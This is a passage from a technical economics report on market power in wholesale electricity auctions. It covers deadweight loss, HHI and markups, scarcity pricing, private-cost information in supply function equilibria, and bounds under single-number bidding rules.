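*Electricity liberalisation in Britain* (Newbery, 2004) blames the early duopolies for rising margins and excessive entry. A new station can hold prices down for 20 to 40 years, and entry limits how far incumbents can raise the average price. *Pool Reform and Competition in Electricity* (Newbery, 1997) concludes that the cost of entering the market set average prices in England and Wales. A short-run calculation may therefore overstate how much buyers overpay in the long run, but it also leaves out the cost of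 surplus plant. Holmberg and Newbery say that the long-run losses from inefficient investment need more research.

### Do markups pay for capacity?

One defence of markups is that they help firms recover fixed costs, which can be as much as half of a generator's total costs. Holmberg and Newbery accept that companies will delay or abandon investment if they cannot recover these costs. An article from the Cato Institute criticises regulators who treat any price above average variable cost as a sign of market power. It argues that if prices never exceeded that level, nobody would build a generator, even in a competitive market.

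This shows that prices must exceed average variable cost, but competitive prices usually already do. In the three-firm market, competitive revenue is 5,000 and production cost is 2,500, because the price equals the cost of each firm's last unit and the earlier units cost less. If fixed costs totaled another 2,500, divided among the firms in proportion to each one's revenue in excess of production cost, the firms would break even without a markup. Borenstein (1999), in *Understanding Competitive Pricing and Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, calls it a myth that firms with large fixed costs need market power to remain profitable.

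The argument has more force for peaking plants, which have the highest running costs and operate only when demand is high. A peaking plant that always sold at its running cost would earn nothing to cover its construction costs. Holmberg and Newbery agree that it needs a markup, but say it should arise only when capacity is fully in use. Every plant is then running, so a higher price cannot shift output to a more expensive one, and no firm could have produced more. In a competitive market, a shortage would raise the price to a cap set at the value of lost load, an estimate of what a consumer would pay to avoid being cut off. The value of lost load in England and Wales was £2,500 per megawatt-hour in 1990.

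Suppose a peaking plant costs £24,500 a year per megawatt to own and £50 per megawatt-hour to run. Ten hours of shortage at a price of £2,500 per megawatt-hour would cover the ownership cost after running costs. A markup of £24.50 over 1,000 hours would raise the same amount, but in most of those hours other plants would have spare capacity, and the markup would reduce consumption or shift production to the wrong firms. Firms with market power recover their fixed costs through markups of this kind, over the whole range of output.

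Market power also tends to attract the wrong plants. Prices near full capacity depend mostly on the price cap and the risk of a shortage, however many firms there are. Market power affects prices more at other times, so Holmberg and Newbery expect it to encourage investment mainly in plants that run outside the peak, rather than in the peak plants that the capacity argument is about.

A weakness of scarcity pricing is that investors have to believe a regulator will tolerate very high prices during a long shortage. An alternative is to lower the price cap and pay generators for being available. The payment for each period equals the probability of a shortage times the difference between the value of lost load and the cap. With a cap of £500, a value of £2,500 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a generator would receive £2 per megawatt-hour of available capacity.

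However, operators find the probability hard to estimate, and large generators can influence it. In England and Wales, companies could raise the payment by withdrawing plant from the auction. The rules later changed so that a withdrawal did not affect the calculated probability for eight days.

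## How the loss changes with the number and size of firms

As the number of firms grows, deadweight loss falls much faster than the markup. In the equal-firms market, each unit of lost output raises the value of the last unit to buyers by 1 and lowers its cost by 1, so it widens the gap between them by 2. The lost output is therefore half the markup, and

deadweight loss = ½ × markup × lost output = markup²/4.

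Halving the markup also halves the lost output, so the loss falls to a quarter of its size. The constant 4 changes with other straight demand and cost curves. If the curves aren't straight, the rule is still roughly right when markups are small.

| Equal firms | HHI | Price | Markup | Lost output | Deadweight loss | Loss as share of maximum welfare (2,500) | Extra sum buyers pay on units they still buy |
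|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 278 | 11.1% | 556 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 57.7 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 60 | 2.4% | 327 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 54.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 24 | 0.94% | 219 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 52.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 0.30% | 130 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 51.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.07% | 64 |

The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares, with shares measured in per cent. Increasing the number of firms from two to ten cuts the markup to about a sixth and the loss to about a thirty-fifth.

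The exact rate for large N comes from the equilibrium equation (N − 1)B² + 2B − N = 0. The Lerner index L equals 1 − B in this market, and substituting 1 − L for B gives

1 − 2NL + (N − 1)L² = 0.

When N is large, L is small and the last term hardly matters, so L is close to 1/(2N). The price is 100/(2 − L), or about 50 + 25L, which comes to 50 + 12.5/N. The lost output equals the rise in price, and the loss is its square:

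deadweight loss ≈ (12.5/N)² = 100²/(64N²).

For equal firms, the HHI expressed as a fraction is 1/N, so the loss is about 156 times the square of the HHI. This approximation is 9 per cent too low with ten firms and about a third too low with two.

The 1/n² rate depends on this model's assumptions that firms maximise profit and sell everything in one auction. Ritz finds in *On welfare losses due to imperfect competition* that losses among n equal firms are of order 1/n⁴ when managers also pursue sales revenue or market share, and that the same holds when firms sell forward for strategic reasons. Doubling the number of firms would then divide the loss by about 16 instead of 4.

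The extra sum that buyers pay falls only in proportion to 1/N. With two firms it is 327, more than five times the deadweight loss of 60, and with ten firms it is 37 times the deadweight loss. A regulator who cares only about efficiency might therefore accept five firms, but buyers would still pay 5.5 per cent too much for each unit, which would matter to a regulator concerned about electricity bills.

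Such deadweight losses can be small. In 1954 Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly at less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. But larger markups cause much larger losses. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) estimates that market power in Chile's three largest manufacturing industries in 1996 cost consumers 10 to 15 per cent of industry revenue and raised profits by 4 to 11 per cent, for a net loss of 3 to 6 per cent.

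Linking two markets can have the same effect as adding firms. If two copies of the two-firm market join, the combined market has four firms and twice the demand, and the loss in each half falls from 60 to about 12. Holmberg and Newbery prove that joining two identical markets lowers markups at every level of capacity use when different companies operate in each. If the same companies operate in both, markups do not change, because no firm gains a rival.

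### Market shares and elasticities

Competition authorities rarely know firms' supply curves, but they usually know market shares. Dividing the markup formula by the price, and measuring quantities as shares of total output, gives

Lerner index of firm i = sᵢ / (demand elasticity + sum over rivals of sⱼ × rival j's supply elasticity).

Here sᵢ is firm i's share of output. A firm's supply elasticity is the percentage by which its offer grows when the price rises by one per cent. Any straight supply curve through the origin has an elasticity of 1. With two equal firms, the demand elasticity at the equilibrium price is 57.7/42.3, or 1.37, so the index is 0.5/(1.37 + 0.5) = 0.27, as before.

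In *A Theory of Bilateral Oligopoly*, Hendricks and McAfee (2010) derive a simpler version in which all firms have the same supply elasticity, so the rivals' term is that elasticity times (1 − sᵢ). In their model, a firm's costs depend on how much of its capacity it uses, and it can overstate its costs only by reporting less capacity than it has. They prove that a firm with more capacity reports a smaller fraction of it. Both of this report's recurring markets fit the model. In the three-firm market, firm 1 in effect reports 36 per cent of its capacity, and the other two report 56 per cent.

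In the Cournot model rivals' outputs are fixed, so their supply elasticities are zero and a firm's Lerner index is its share divided by the demand elasticity. Averaging over firms, weighted by output, gives

average Lerner index = HHI / demand elasticity.

This rule is the usual justification for measuring market power by the HHI, which Hendricks and McAfee describe as the standard tool for analysing concentration despite its well-known flaws. The rule overstates markups when rivals respond to a higher price by producing more. At the same demand elasticity as above, it gives a markup of 0.37 instead of 0.27 for two equal firms, and 0.095 instead of 0.051 for ten.

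The Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities, overstates the loss by more than it overstates the markup, because the loss is proportional to the square of the markup. In the equal-firms market, the Cournot loss would be 1/(2N + 1)² of maximum welfare, which is 4 per cent with two firms and 0.23 per cent with ten. As N grows, this approaches four times the supply-function loss. A firm that raises its price in a large supply-function market loses about as many sales to its rivals as to buyers cutting back, so its markup is about half the Cournot markup.

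The Cournot rule can give impossible answers for electricity. With five equal firms and a demand elasticity of 0.1, it gives a Lerner index of 0.2/0.1 = 2, but the index cannot exceed 1 unless marginal cost is negative. If rivals' supply elasticity is 1, the supply-function formula gives 0.2/(0.1 + 0.8), or 0.22.

Market shares do not determine the supply elasticity. Hendricks and McAfee show that this elasticity is very large when marginal costs are nearly flat, so that markups almost vanish, and close to zero when marginal costs are steep. Two markets with the same shares and demand can therefore have very different markups.

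One response is to calculate a range for the loss instead of a single figure. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Robust Welfare under Imperfect Competition*, do this for the deadweight loss from a tax increase. They start from the price and quantity before and after the increase, and then assume limits on two unknowns:

- the pass-through rate, which is how much the price rises for each dollar of tax;
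- the conduct parameter, which is the Lerner index times the demand elasticity. It is 0 for price takers and 1 for a monopolist, and under Cournot competition with unequal firms it equals the HHI as a fraction.

They then find the highest and lowest losses that fit. In a supply-function market, the HHI is a natural upper limit for the conduct parameter, because any response by rivals pushes the parameter below the HHI. With two equal firms, the parameter is 0.37 and the HHI is 0.5. With ten equal firms, the parameter is 0.054 and the HHI is 0.1.

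### Mergers and the change in the HHI

The US merger guidelines use both the level of the HHI before a merger and how much the merger would raise it. Recent theory gives more weight to the change. *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers* (2024) finds that the predicted harm to consumers depends closely on the change and not on the level. It models firms that each sell several differentiated products, which electricity companies do not. Nocke and Schutz (2025) study similar markets in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*. Their working paper shows that the level of the HHI adequately measures the welfare distortion from market power, and that the change is a good approximation of what a merger adds to that distortion.

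In the market with equal firms, the initial level of the HHI seems to matter more for deadweight loss than for prices. If ten firms merge into five, the HHI rises by 1,000, the price by 1.4 and the loss by 6. If the number of firms falls from three to two, each 1,000-point rise in the HHI adds about 1.7 to the price, a similar amount, but about 22 to the loss, nearly four times as much.

Authorities usually predict the new HHI by adding the merging firms' shares. Hendricks and McAfee object that this is inconsistent with the theory behind the index, because the merged firm will restrict its output and end up with a smaller share than the sum. They instead calculate each firm's capacity from the pre-merger shares, then solve for the new equilibrium.

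### Two firms and five in England and Wales

Green and Newbery's simulations used estimates of actual generating costs and let demand vary over the year. With two generators, the average loss was 8.5 to 9.8 per cent of profits. With five equal generators, the loss was about one-seventh of that, at 1.3 per cent, according to Holmberg and Newbery. Losses are lower in the equal-firms market, but they also fall by a factor of seven, from 3.9 to 0.55 per cent of profits.

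With five generating companies, the simulated market was also too competitive to attract new ones, which would have built unnecessary stations. Green and Newbery therefore preferred to split the two existing companies into five rather than wait for others to enter.

Their simulation with entry shows that the HHI can be a poor guide to the loss. The two incumbents had shares of 26 per cent each, which together contribute 1,352 to the HHI. If no other company had more than 10 per cent, the HHI would have been about 1,800 at most, below the 2,000 of five equal firms. Yet the loss was 4.9 per cent of profits, nearly four times as high as with five equal firms. The two incumbents still owned most of the costlier coal-fired stations, which set the price, so competition among those stations had changed much less than the overall shares suggest.

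### Hours of tight supply

In the equal-firms market, the loss is the same share of profits at every level of demand, because the firms never run out of capacity. With limited capacity it depends heavily on the load factor, which is output as a share of total capacity. Holmberg and Newbery derive the relation for N equal firms with constant marginal costs and straight-line demand. If x is the load factor and w is the loss divided by profits, then

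x^(N − 2) = 2Nw × [(N − 1) / (N − 2 + 2Nw)]^(N − 1).

The formula assumes the equilibrium with the highest prices, so it gives a worst case. It produces these losses:

| Load factor | Five equal firms | Ten equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% of profits | 0.007% of profits |
| 70% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.9% |

The HHI is 2,000 in every row of the first column of results and 1,000 in every row of the second, but the loss grows ninefold in the first and more than a hundredfold in the second. At a 50 per cent load factor, a firm that raises its price faces rivals with plenty of spare plant. At 90 per cent they have little left to offer. (Very close to full capacity the formula overstates the loss, since firms could not have produced the missing output anyway.)

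Holmberg and Newbery also ran simulations with the generating costs of England and Wales in 1988/89. Those marginal costs rise with output, which makes the loss vary less with the load factor. In all their cases, the loss with five equal firms stays below 1 per cent of profits at load factors below 50 per cent. With ten, it stays below 1 per cent up to a load factor of about 90 per cent, according to their slides. They conclude that a market without forward contracts needs five to ten equal firms to keep the average loss below 1 per cent of average profits, and more if the firms are unequal.

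### When firms differ in size

The three-firm market shows how much firm size affects the loss when the number of firms stays the same. Demand remains 100 and the industry's lowest possible cost remains 2,500, but capacity is divided so that firm 1's efficient share is a third, a half or three-quarters. When its share is three-quarters, the three firms' marginal costs are 2q/3, 4q and 4q. The equilibrium follows from the same equations as before.

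| Efficient shares (%) | Equilibrium shares (%) | HHI at efficient shares | HHI at equilibrium shares | Price | Wasted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 100 | 0 |
| 50, 25, 25 | 39.0, 30.5, 30.5 | 3,750 | 3,382 | 108.6 | 120 |
| 75, 12.5, 12.5 | 45.3, 27.4, 27.4 | 5,938 | 3,548 | 175.5 | 1,177 |

The waste rises from zero to 47 per cent of the minimum cost, while the HHI calculated from the shares an authority would observe rises by only 6 per cent, because the large firm withholds so much output that the market looks almost evenly divided. The HHI can even fall when the waste rises. When firm 1 overstates its costs and the other two bid truthfully, as in the first example of a misreport, the three firms sell equal amounts, so the HHI falls from 3,750 to 3,333 while the waste rises from 0 to 278.

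The US guidelines have generally called for capacity shares, whereas Hendricks and McAfee point out that the markup formulas use output shares, which are also easier to observe. Output shares are right for calculating markups, but capacity shares are a better rough guide to misallocation in this example because withholding does not affect them.

A large number of firms doesn't guarantee a small loss either. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012) prove in *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* that when firms choose quantities and demand is linear, an equilibrium achieves at least two-thirds of maximum welfare. In earlier work on a related family of demand curves, the worst case was one efficient firm sharing the market with infinitely many inefficient ones.

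With demand of 100 − p, welfare falls to the two-thirds limit if one firm produces at no cost and the others each have a constant marginal cost of 33.3. The price is then 33.3. The efficient firm sells 33.3 units, and the others together sell another 33.3 that the efficient firm could have produced at no cost. Welfare is 3,333 instead of 5,000. The HHI is 2,500, the same as for four equal firms, but with four equal firms that have no costs, the loss would be only 4 per cent of maximum welfare instead of a third.

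The loss would be smaller if these firms submitted supply functions. The inefficient firms would offer any amount at a price of 33.3, so the efficient firm would do best to charge just under that and sell all 66.7 units itself. There would be no misallocation, and the loss would be 11 per cent.

### Norway's 153 hydropower producers

Holmberg (2007), in *Supply Function Equilibrium with Asymmetric Capacities and Constant Marginal Costs*, tested how well equal firms can approximate a market of unequal firms. According to Holmberg and Newbery, he modelled the 153 hydropower producers in Norway's real-time market, where the grid operator buys extra power to correct last-minute imbalances. The producers' HHI is 1,222, almost the same as the 1,250 of eight equal firms.

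Prices in the two markets still differ. Small producers add smaller markups, so they reach full capacity at lower prices. When the operator needs little extra power, many producers compete to supply it, and the price is lower than with eight equal firms. As the operator needs more, the small producers reach full capacity and only the large ones can supply the rest, so the price rises above the price with eight equal firms. Holmberg concludes that treating firms of unequal size as equal tends to overestimate markups when the operator needs little extra power and underestimate them when it needs a lot.

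A hypothetical market with the same HHI shows why. Suppose one firm has 34 per cent of capacity and 66 others have 1 per cent each. The HHI is 34² + 66, or 1,222. If demand is fixed and exceeds 66 per cent of capacity, the small firms cannot meet it alone. The large firm is then pivotal, and only a price cap limits what it can charge for the remaining demand. With eight equal firms, no firm is pivotal until demand exceeds 87.5 per cent of capacity.

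Yearly averages can hide this difference. If the unequal market has lower prices in most hours and much higher prices in a few, its average price might look competitive even though nearly all of its deadweight loss occurs in those few hours, when supply is tight.

### Which plants and which owners to count

The HHI also depends on where an analyst draws the market's boundary. The HHI change attributed to a merger is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, and *Market Definition* (2024) shows that a narrower boundary always increases it. The HHI itself can rise or fall. Three firms with shares of 98, 1 and 1 per cent have an HHI of 9,606, but a boundary that leaves out the largest firm reduces it to 5,000. In electricity, the appropriate boundary can shift within a day because a full transmission line shuts out distant plants.

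Ownership may also be the wrong unit to count. Owners of large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market commonly use software that calculates and submits their bids. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, tested whether batteries with different owners but the same software compete as hard as ownership-based calculations assume.

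For each battery, he lowered the price of capacity offered above the market price to that price and recalculated the market outcome. This gave the extra profit the battery would have earned, net of the value of keeping the energy for later, and the effect on every other battery's profit. In the evening peak, capacity that could have been sold at a profit went unsold when selling it would have reduced the profits of other owners' batteries on the same software. In the best-fitting estimate, those profits count nearly as much as the battery's own.

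The effect appears only where one provider runs more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Similarity between batteries does not seem to explain it. Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 made-up groups of similar batteries running different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year for the 2025 battery fleet. Most of that is probably a transfer rather than deadweight loss, since demand barely responds to price in the short run. The estimate holds all other bids fixed, so it leaves out rivals' responses. In the intervals used for the estimate, the batteries that one provider was running near the market price belonged to an average of 2.2 separate companies, which an HHI based on ownership would count as independent competitors.

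## When each firm knows only its own costs

The calculations so far assume that every firm knows its rivals' costs, but electricity companies often don't. Vives (2008), in the first version of *Strategic Supply Function Competition with Private Information*, lists what a generating company knows better than its rivals do, such as whether a plant will be available tomorrow, how much water its reservoirs hold, and the terms of its fuel contracts. Some gas contracts, for example, oblige a company to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses the gas. Gas up to that amount costs the company nothing extra, and rivals don't know what the amount is.

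Not knowing rivals' costs does not by itself change the equilibrium. A firm's supply curve sets the quantity it offers at each price, so the quantity it sells can adjust to rivals' unknown costs just as it adjusts to unknown demand. The equilibrium changes when firms are also unsure of their own costs and those costs tend to move together, for instance because their fuel contracts follow the same international prices.

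### The model

*Strategic Supply Function Competition With Private Information* (Vives, 2011), the published version of the model, studies n firms facing a downward-sloping demand curve. Firm i's cost of producing q units is θᵢq + λq²/2, so its marginal cost is θᵢ + λq. The slope λ is the same for every firm. The θ's are random, with the same mean and variance for each firm and a correlation of ρ between any two. Before bidding, each firm receives a signal equal to its own θ plus a random error. The θ's and the errors are normally distributed.

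Each firm then submits a straight line whose position depends on its signal. Vives's 2009 working paper proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all firms use the same straight-line rule, provided ρ is less than 1. He does not look for equilibria with other curves. The markup formula still holds, except that a firm has to use its expected marginal cost:

p − (expected θᵢ + λqᵢ) = qᵢ / (sum of rivals' slopes − D′).

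The expected θᵢ depends on the firm's signal and also on the price.

### What a firm can infer from a high price

A firm with a high cost signal offers less at every price, so a higher average signal raises the market price. A firm that knows its rivals' supply rule can therefore infer the average signal from the price. If firms' costs are positively correlated, a high average is evidence that the firm's own costs are higher than its signal alone would indicate.

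Before it sees the price, a firm deciding how much to offer at 80 can estimate what its costs would be if the price turned out to be 80. That estimate is higher than the one for a price of 60, so the firm adds fewer units between 60 and 80 than it would if it knew its costs. This resembles the winner's curse in ordinary auctions, where a bidder who ignores what winning implies about the other bids tends to pay too much.

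Apart from a constant, a firm's best estimate of its cost is a weighted sum of its own signal and the average signal. The weight on the average, divided by the weight on its own signal, is

M = nρφ / [(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ + φ)],

where φ is the variance of the signal errors divided by the variance of costs. M is zero if costs are uncorrelated or signals are exact, and the equilibrium is then the same as if all firms shared their information. It rises with the correlation and with the noise in the signals.

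The firms' replies to one another reinforce this caution, because each firm's best markup rises when its rivals' offers respond less to the price.

The equal-firms market with two firms shows how far this can go. Suppose each firm's marginal cost is θ + 2q, where θ averages zero, and the signal errors vary as much as the costs do. Solving Vives's equations gives:

| Correlation of costs | Slope of each curve | Average price | Underproduction loss at average costs |
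|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.13 | 55.3 | 28 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 57.7 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 58.9 | 79 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 0.8 | −0.29 | 63.1 | 171 |
| close to 1 | −0.5 | 66.7 | 278 |

When costs are uncorrelated, the price is 57.7, the same as when the firms know each other's costs. At a correlation of 0.45, what a firm infers from a higher price exactly offsets its incentive to sell more, so each firm offers a fixed quantity and the price is the Cournot price of 60. Above 0.45, the firms offer less at higher prices and the price exceeds the Cournot level, which is impossible in Klemperer and Meyer's model. As the correlation approaches 1, the price approaches the 66.7 that a monopolist or cartel would charge, even though the firms have no agreement.

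This equilibrium no longer exists when signals are noisy and the correlation is exactly 1. All firms then have the same θ. If the price revealed θ, no firm would use its own signal in its bid, so the price could not reveal anything.

Electricity auctions do not accept supply curves that slope downwards. Vives points out that firms that would like to submit such curves may offer fixed quantities instead, so the rule limits their market power. He finds that the rule helps when the number of sellers is moderate.

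If demand is fixed, the equilibrium curves always slope upwards, but an equilibrium exists only when M is less than n − 2. In the three-firm market with capacity divided equally, each firm's marginal cost is θ + 1.5q, the competitive price is 50, and the equilibrium price with known costs is 100. With private information, the average price is 100/(1 − M), which is 200 when M is one half and grows without limit as M approaches 1.

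### Which losses come from information

No firm knows all the costs, but this causes no welfare loss directly. A firm can learn as much about its own cost from its signal and the price as it could from all the firms' signals combined. Vives shows that price takers with the same signals would therefore reach the efficient outcome, given what the firms collectively know. All the deadweight loss comes from markups, and private information increases the loss by making markups larger.

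He divides the loss into the part that would remain if the firms shared their signals and the part that private information adds. With two firms and a correlation of 0.8, the two parts of the underproduction loss are 60 and 111.

Some output is also misallocated between the firms, even though they are identical before they learn their signals. Suppose the signals imply that one firm's θ is 12 higher than the other's. The lower-cost firm should make 6 more units. In equilibrium it makes only 4.4 more if costs are uncorrelated and 3.5 more at a correlation of 0.8, because larger markups make the firms' outputs too similar. But such cost differences are rarer when costs are highly correlated, so misallocation can fall as the correlation rises. If signals are exact, the total loss falls as the correlation rises in all of Vives's simulations.

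In the Cournot model, part of the welfare loss comes from unused information. Firms choose quantities and can't adjust them to the price, so each relies on its own signal. This causes a loss even if every firm is a price taker. When there are few firms and their costs are highly correlated, however, Vives's simulations show a smaller total loss under Cournot competition than under supply-function competition, because supply-function markups are so large.

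Public information can reduce or increase the markups. Vives finds that a precise enough public estimate of the common part of costs can restore efficiency, as can a suitable subsidy. If firms already know the average cost, an unexpectedly high price means their signals were too high, so each firm lowers its cost estimate and offers more. But the 2009 paper also shows that firms become more cautious if they merely start with a narrower range of possible costs, because their own signals are then less useful and they rely more on the price.

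### How fast the loss falls as the market grows

Vives enlarges the market by adding buyers and sellers in equal numbers, so that demand per firm stays the same. He also interprets this as a market with free entry, where the number of firms grows with the number of consumers. As the number of firms, n, grows, the gap between the equilibrium price and the price-taking price shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the deadweight loss per firm in proportion to 1/n². Both rates are the same as when costs are known. The total deadweight loss falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/n, because the number of firms is growing.

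The loss can still be much larger at any given size. In the two-firm example, let each additional pair of firms bring another 100 − p of demand:

| Firms | Price, correlation 0 | Price, correlation 0.8 | Loss per pair, correlation 0 | Loss per pair, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 60 | 171 |
| 10 | 51.3 | 55.5 | 1.7 | 30 |
| 50 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 0.06 | 2.0 |

The losses are again for underproduction at average costs. Fifty firms with correlated costs perform about as well as ten with uncorrelated costs. Vives's equations imply that in a large market, private information multiplies the price gap by about 1 + M and the loss from underproduction by about (1 + M)². M approaches 5 here as the market grows, so the multiples approach 6 and 36.

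The rates also depend on how the market grows. If the total amount of information is fixed, so that each firm's signal gets noisier as more firms enter, the equilibrium breaks down in the limit instead of becoming competitive. If firms enter but demand does not grow, the loss does not necessarily fall. Vives's 2011 *Supplement* to the published paper reports simulations in which the loss is higher with three firms than with two when the correlation is close to 1.

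A more basic limitation is the assumption that each firm receives a single signal about its own cost. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021), in *Information, market power, and price volatility*, allow any number of normally distributed signals in a similar model of competing buyers. They prove that any degree of market power can then arise with any number of traders, even if everyone is almost fully informed. Suppose traders know the trader-specific part of each value but have slightly noisy signals of the common part. A higher price is then a sign that the good is worth more to everyone, so traders cut their demand less as the price rises, and market power is high. Market power is lower if they know the common part and are slightly unsure of the trader-specific part.

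Vives's rates therefore describe what happens as a market grows under one kind of information. In supply-function competition, the number of firms alone does not determine the markup. According to Bergemann and colleagues, it does under Cournot competition, because firms cannot make their quantities depend on the price.

### Do people draw the inference?

In *Information Frictions and Market Power*, Bayona, Brandts and Vives (2020) tested the theory with 384 students at the University of Valencia. The main comparison used 144 of them, half in markets where sellers' costs were uncorrelated and half in markets where the correlation was 0.6. Three sellers competed to supply a fixed demand. In each of 25 rounds, a seller saw a signal of its cost and named prices for its first and second units, and a computer drew a straight supply curve through these two points. After each round, the sellers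 saw the price, everyone's actual costs, and their rivals' curves and profits. The computer reassigned sellers to markets every round within groups of 12, which made collusion difficult.

With φ at 0.36, M is about 0.63 in the correlated markets. The theory predicts that a seller's asking price will rise about 4.4 times as fast from one unit to the next in these markets as in the uncorrelated ones. *Supply Function Competition, Private Information, and Market Power* (2016), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the asking price rose by an average of 7.79 per unit in the correlated markets and 6.05 in the uncorrelated ones over all 25 rounds, or 1.3 times as fast. The difference was not statistically significant.

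In the uncorrelated markets, the average supply curve was close to the prediction. In the correlated markets, sellers were predicted to ask about 68 per cent of their signal for the first unit and then raise their price steeply, but the median seller asked 99 per cent for the first unit. Prices averaged 93 per cent of the predicted level in the uncorrelated markets and 73 per cent in the correlated ones. Profits were 40 and 12 per cent of their predicted levels, respectively.

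Despite these lower prices, deadweight loss was higher than predicted in both treatments because sellers' bids varied so much that higher-cost sellers often produced in place of lower-cost ones.

Bayona and colleagues checked whether the subjects simply found the statistics too hard. They gave 24 new subjects the expected value of their own and their rivals' costs after each signal, along with a tool for trying out bids, but average behaviour hardly changed. Subjects seem to struggle to work out what a price would imply before they see it, which people also find hard in simpler experiments on voting and bargaining.

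How many subjects drew the inference is less certain. A statistical model sorted those in the correlated markets into four types:

| Type of bidder | Predicted effect of a seller's output on price (1 = uncorrelated equilibrium) | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Uses market power and learns from the price | 4.4 | 5% |
| Uses market power, ignores what the price implies | 1.0 | 46% |
| Price taker who learns from the price | 0.8 | 48% |
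| Price taker who ignores what the price implies | 0.5 | 1% |

The predictions for the two large groups are too close to tell the groups apart reliably. In the uncorrelated markets, the same method classed only 9 per cent of subjects as price takers, and it is hard to see why correlated costs would make so many more people ignore their market power. The earlier account grouped the bids differently. It found that in the last five rounds, half the subjects bid roughly as if costs were uncorrelated, and 42 per cent bid close to the best reply to the others' actual bids.

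These results are compatible because a seller who draws the right inference from the price, but whose rivals don't, should be only moderately cautious and choose a supply curve between the two equilibria. The large markups in the theory require all sellers to draw that inference and expect the others to do the same, so a substantial minority of careful bidders would barely raise the average price.

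In further treatments with noisier signals, the variance of the signal errors was 36 times the variance of costs, and the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.175 to keep the predicted market power similar. Correlated costs now raised markups significantly, though by much less than predicted. Bayona and colleagues suggest that subjects may have given the price more attention when their own signals were poor.

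One of Vives's applications is the Texas balancing market, where small companies' offers respond less to price than the theory with known costs predicts. Vives suggests that these companies bid more cautiously because they have worse cost information, while the economists who documented the pattern attribute it to the complexity of bidding. The noisy-signal treatments showed an effect in the direction Vives suggests, but it was small.

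In theory, competition authorities could mistake cautious bidding for collusion, because both produce high margins. Bayona and colleagues argue that, since their subjects did not bid that cautiously, high prices in real markets would point to some kind of collusion. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. Ordinary market power raises prices even when firms neither collude nor infer anything from the price, and electricity companies bid every day for years, which gives them far more practice than students get in 25 rounds.

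## Bounds on the loss when each bid is a single number

The losses in the examples so far depend on each firm's costs, which an operator doesn't know. An operator can instead use the price of anarchy, which is the worst ratio of total cost at an equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost, over all the costs the firms might have. If demand is certain and firms may submit any curves, this ratio has no useful upper bound, because nearly any division of output can then be an equilibrium.

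Johari and Tsitsiklis limit the welfare loss by allowing each firm to submit only one number. They describe a tradeoff in which bids must be flexible enough for firms to convey their costs at least roughly, but the same flexibility helps firms misstate those costs.

When demand is known, a firm can make its best reply by bidding a single number. Restricting bids to one number therefore limits the firm's markup only through the slopes of its rivals' curves.

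### Bidding the revenue a firm gives up

Suppose N firms compete to meet a fixed demand D. Each submits a number w, and the operator treats it as the supply curve

S(p, w) = D − w/p.

Multiplying by p gives the firm's revenue, pD − w. Since pD is everything that buyers pay, w is the part of that total that the firm is willing to forgo. A higher w means less output at any given price. Total supply equals demand when

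p = (sum of all w) / ((N − 1)D).

In the three-firm market, price takers would bid 2,500, 3,750 and 3,750. The price is then 10,000/200 = 50, and outputs are 50, 25 and 25, as in the competitive equilibrium.

The curves describe cost poorly. Firm 1's curve, 100 − 2,500/p, offers 0 units at a price of 25 and 75 units at a price of 100, while its true marginal cost curve would offer 25 and 100 units at those prices. The two curves agree at the competitive price, which is enough for the rule if demand is known.

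No equilibrium exists when each firm bids the revenue it wants and the operator divides output in proportion to the bids. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026), a study of how blockchain networks can buy computing work, explains why. A firm can raise its revenue without limit by raising its bid, while its cost can never exceed the cost of meeting all demand. Having each firm bid the revenue it forgoes avoids this problem. Johari (2004) developed that idea in a doctoral thesis, *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, which also covers buyers competing for capacity on communication networks.

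### How the rule limits markups

When the price rises by a dollar, a firm selling s units on the curve D − w/p offers (D − s)/p more. Adding this up over the rivals of firm i gives a combined slope of ((N − 2)D + sᵢ)/p. By the markup formula,

Lerner index = sᵢ / ((N − 2)D + sᵢ),

which is the same as

price = marginal cost × (1 + sᵢ / ((N − 2)D)).

Under this rule, rivals that sell little respond the most to a higher price, whereas with linear bids of the form q = bp they respond little, because a rival's slope is its output divided by the price.

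For the three-firm market, (N − 2)D is 100, and the equilibrium condition is

q₁(1 + q₁/100) = 2q₂(1 + q₂/100).

Since firms 2 and 3 sell (100 − q₁)/2 each, this reduces to q₁² + 600q₁ − 30,000 = 0, and the positive solution is 46.4. The price is 67.9.

| | Bid w | Output | Marginal cost | Lerner index | Production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 3,641 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 0.32 | 1,077 |
| Firm 2 | 4,974 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 0.21 | 718 |
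| Firm 3 | 4,974 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 0.21 | 718 |
| Total | | 100 | | | 2,513 |

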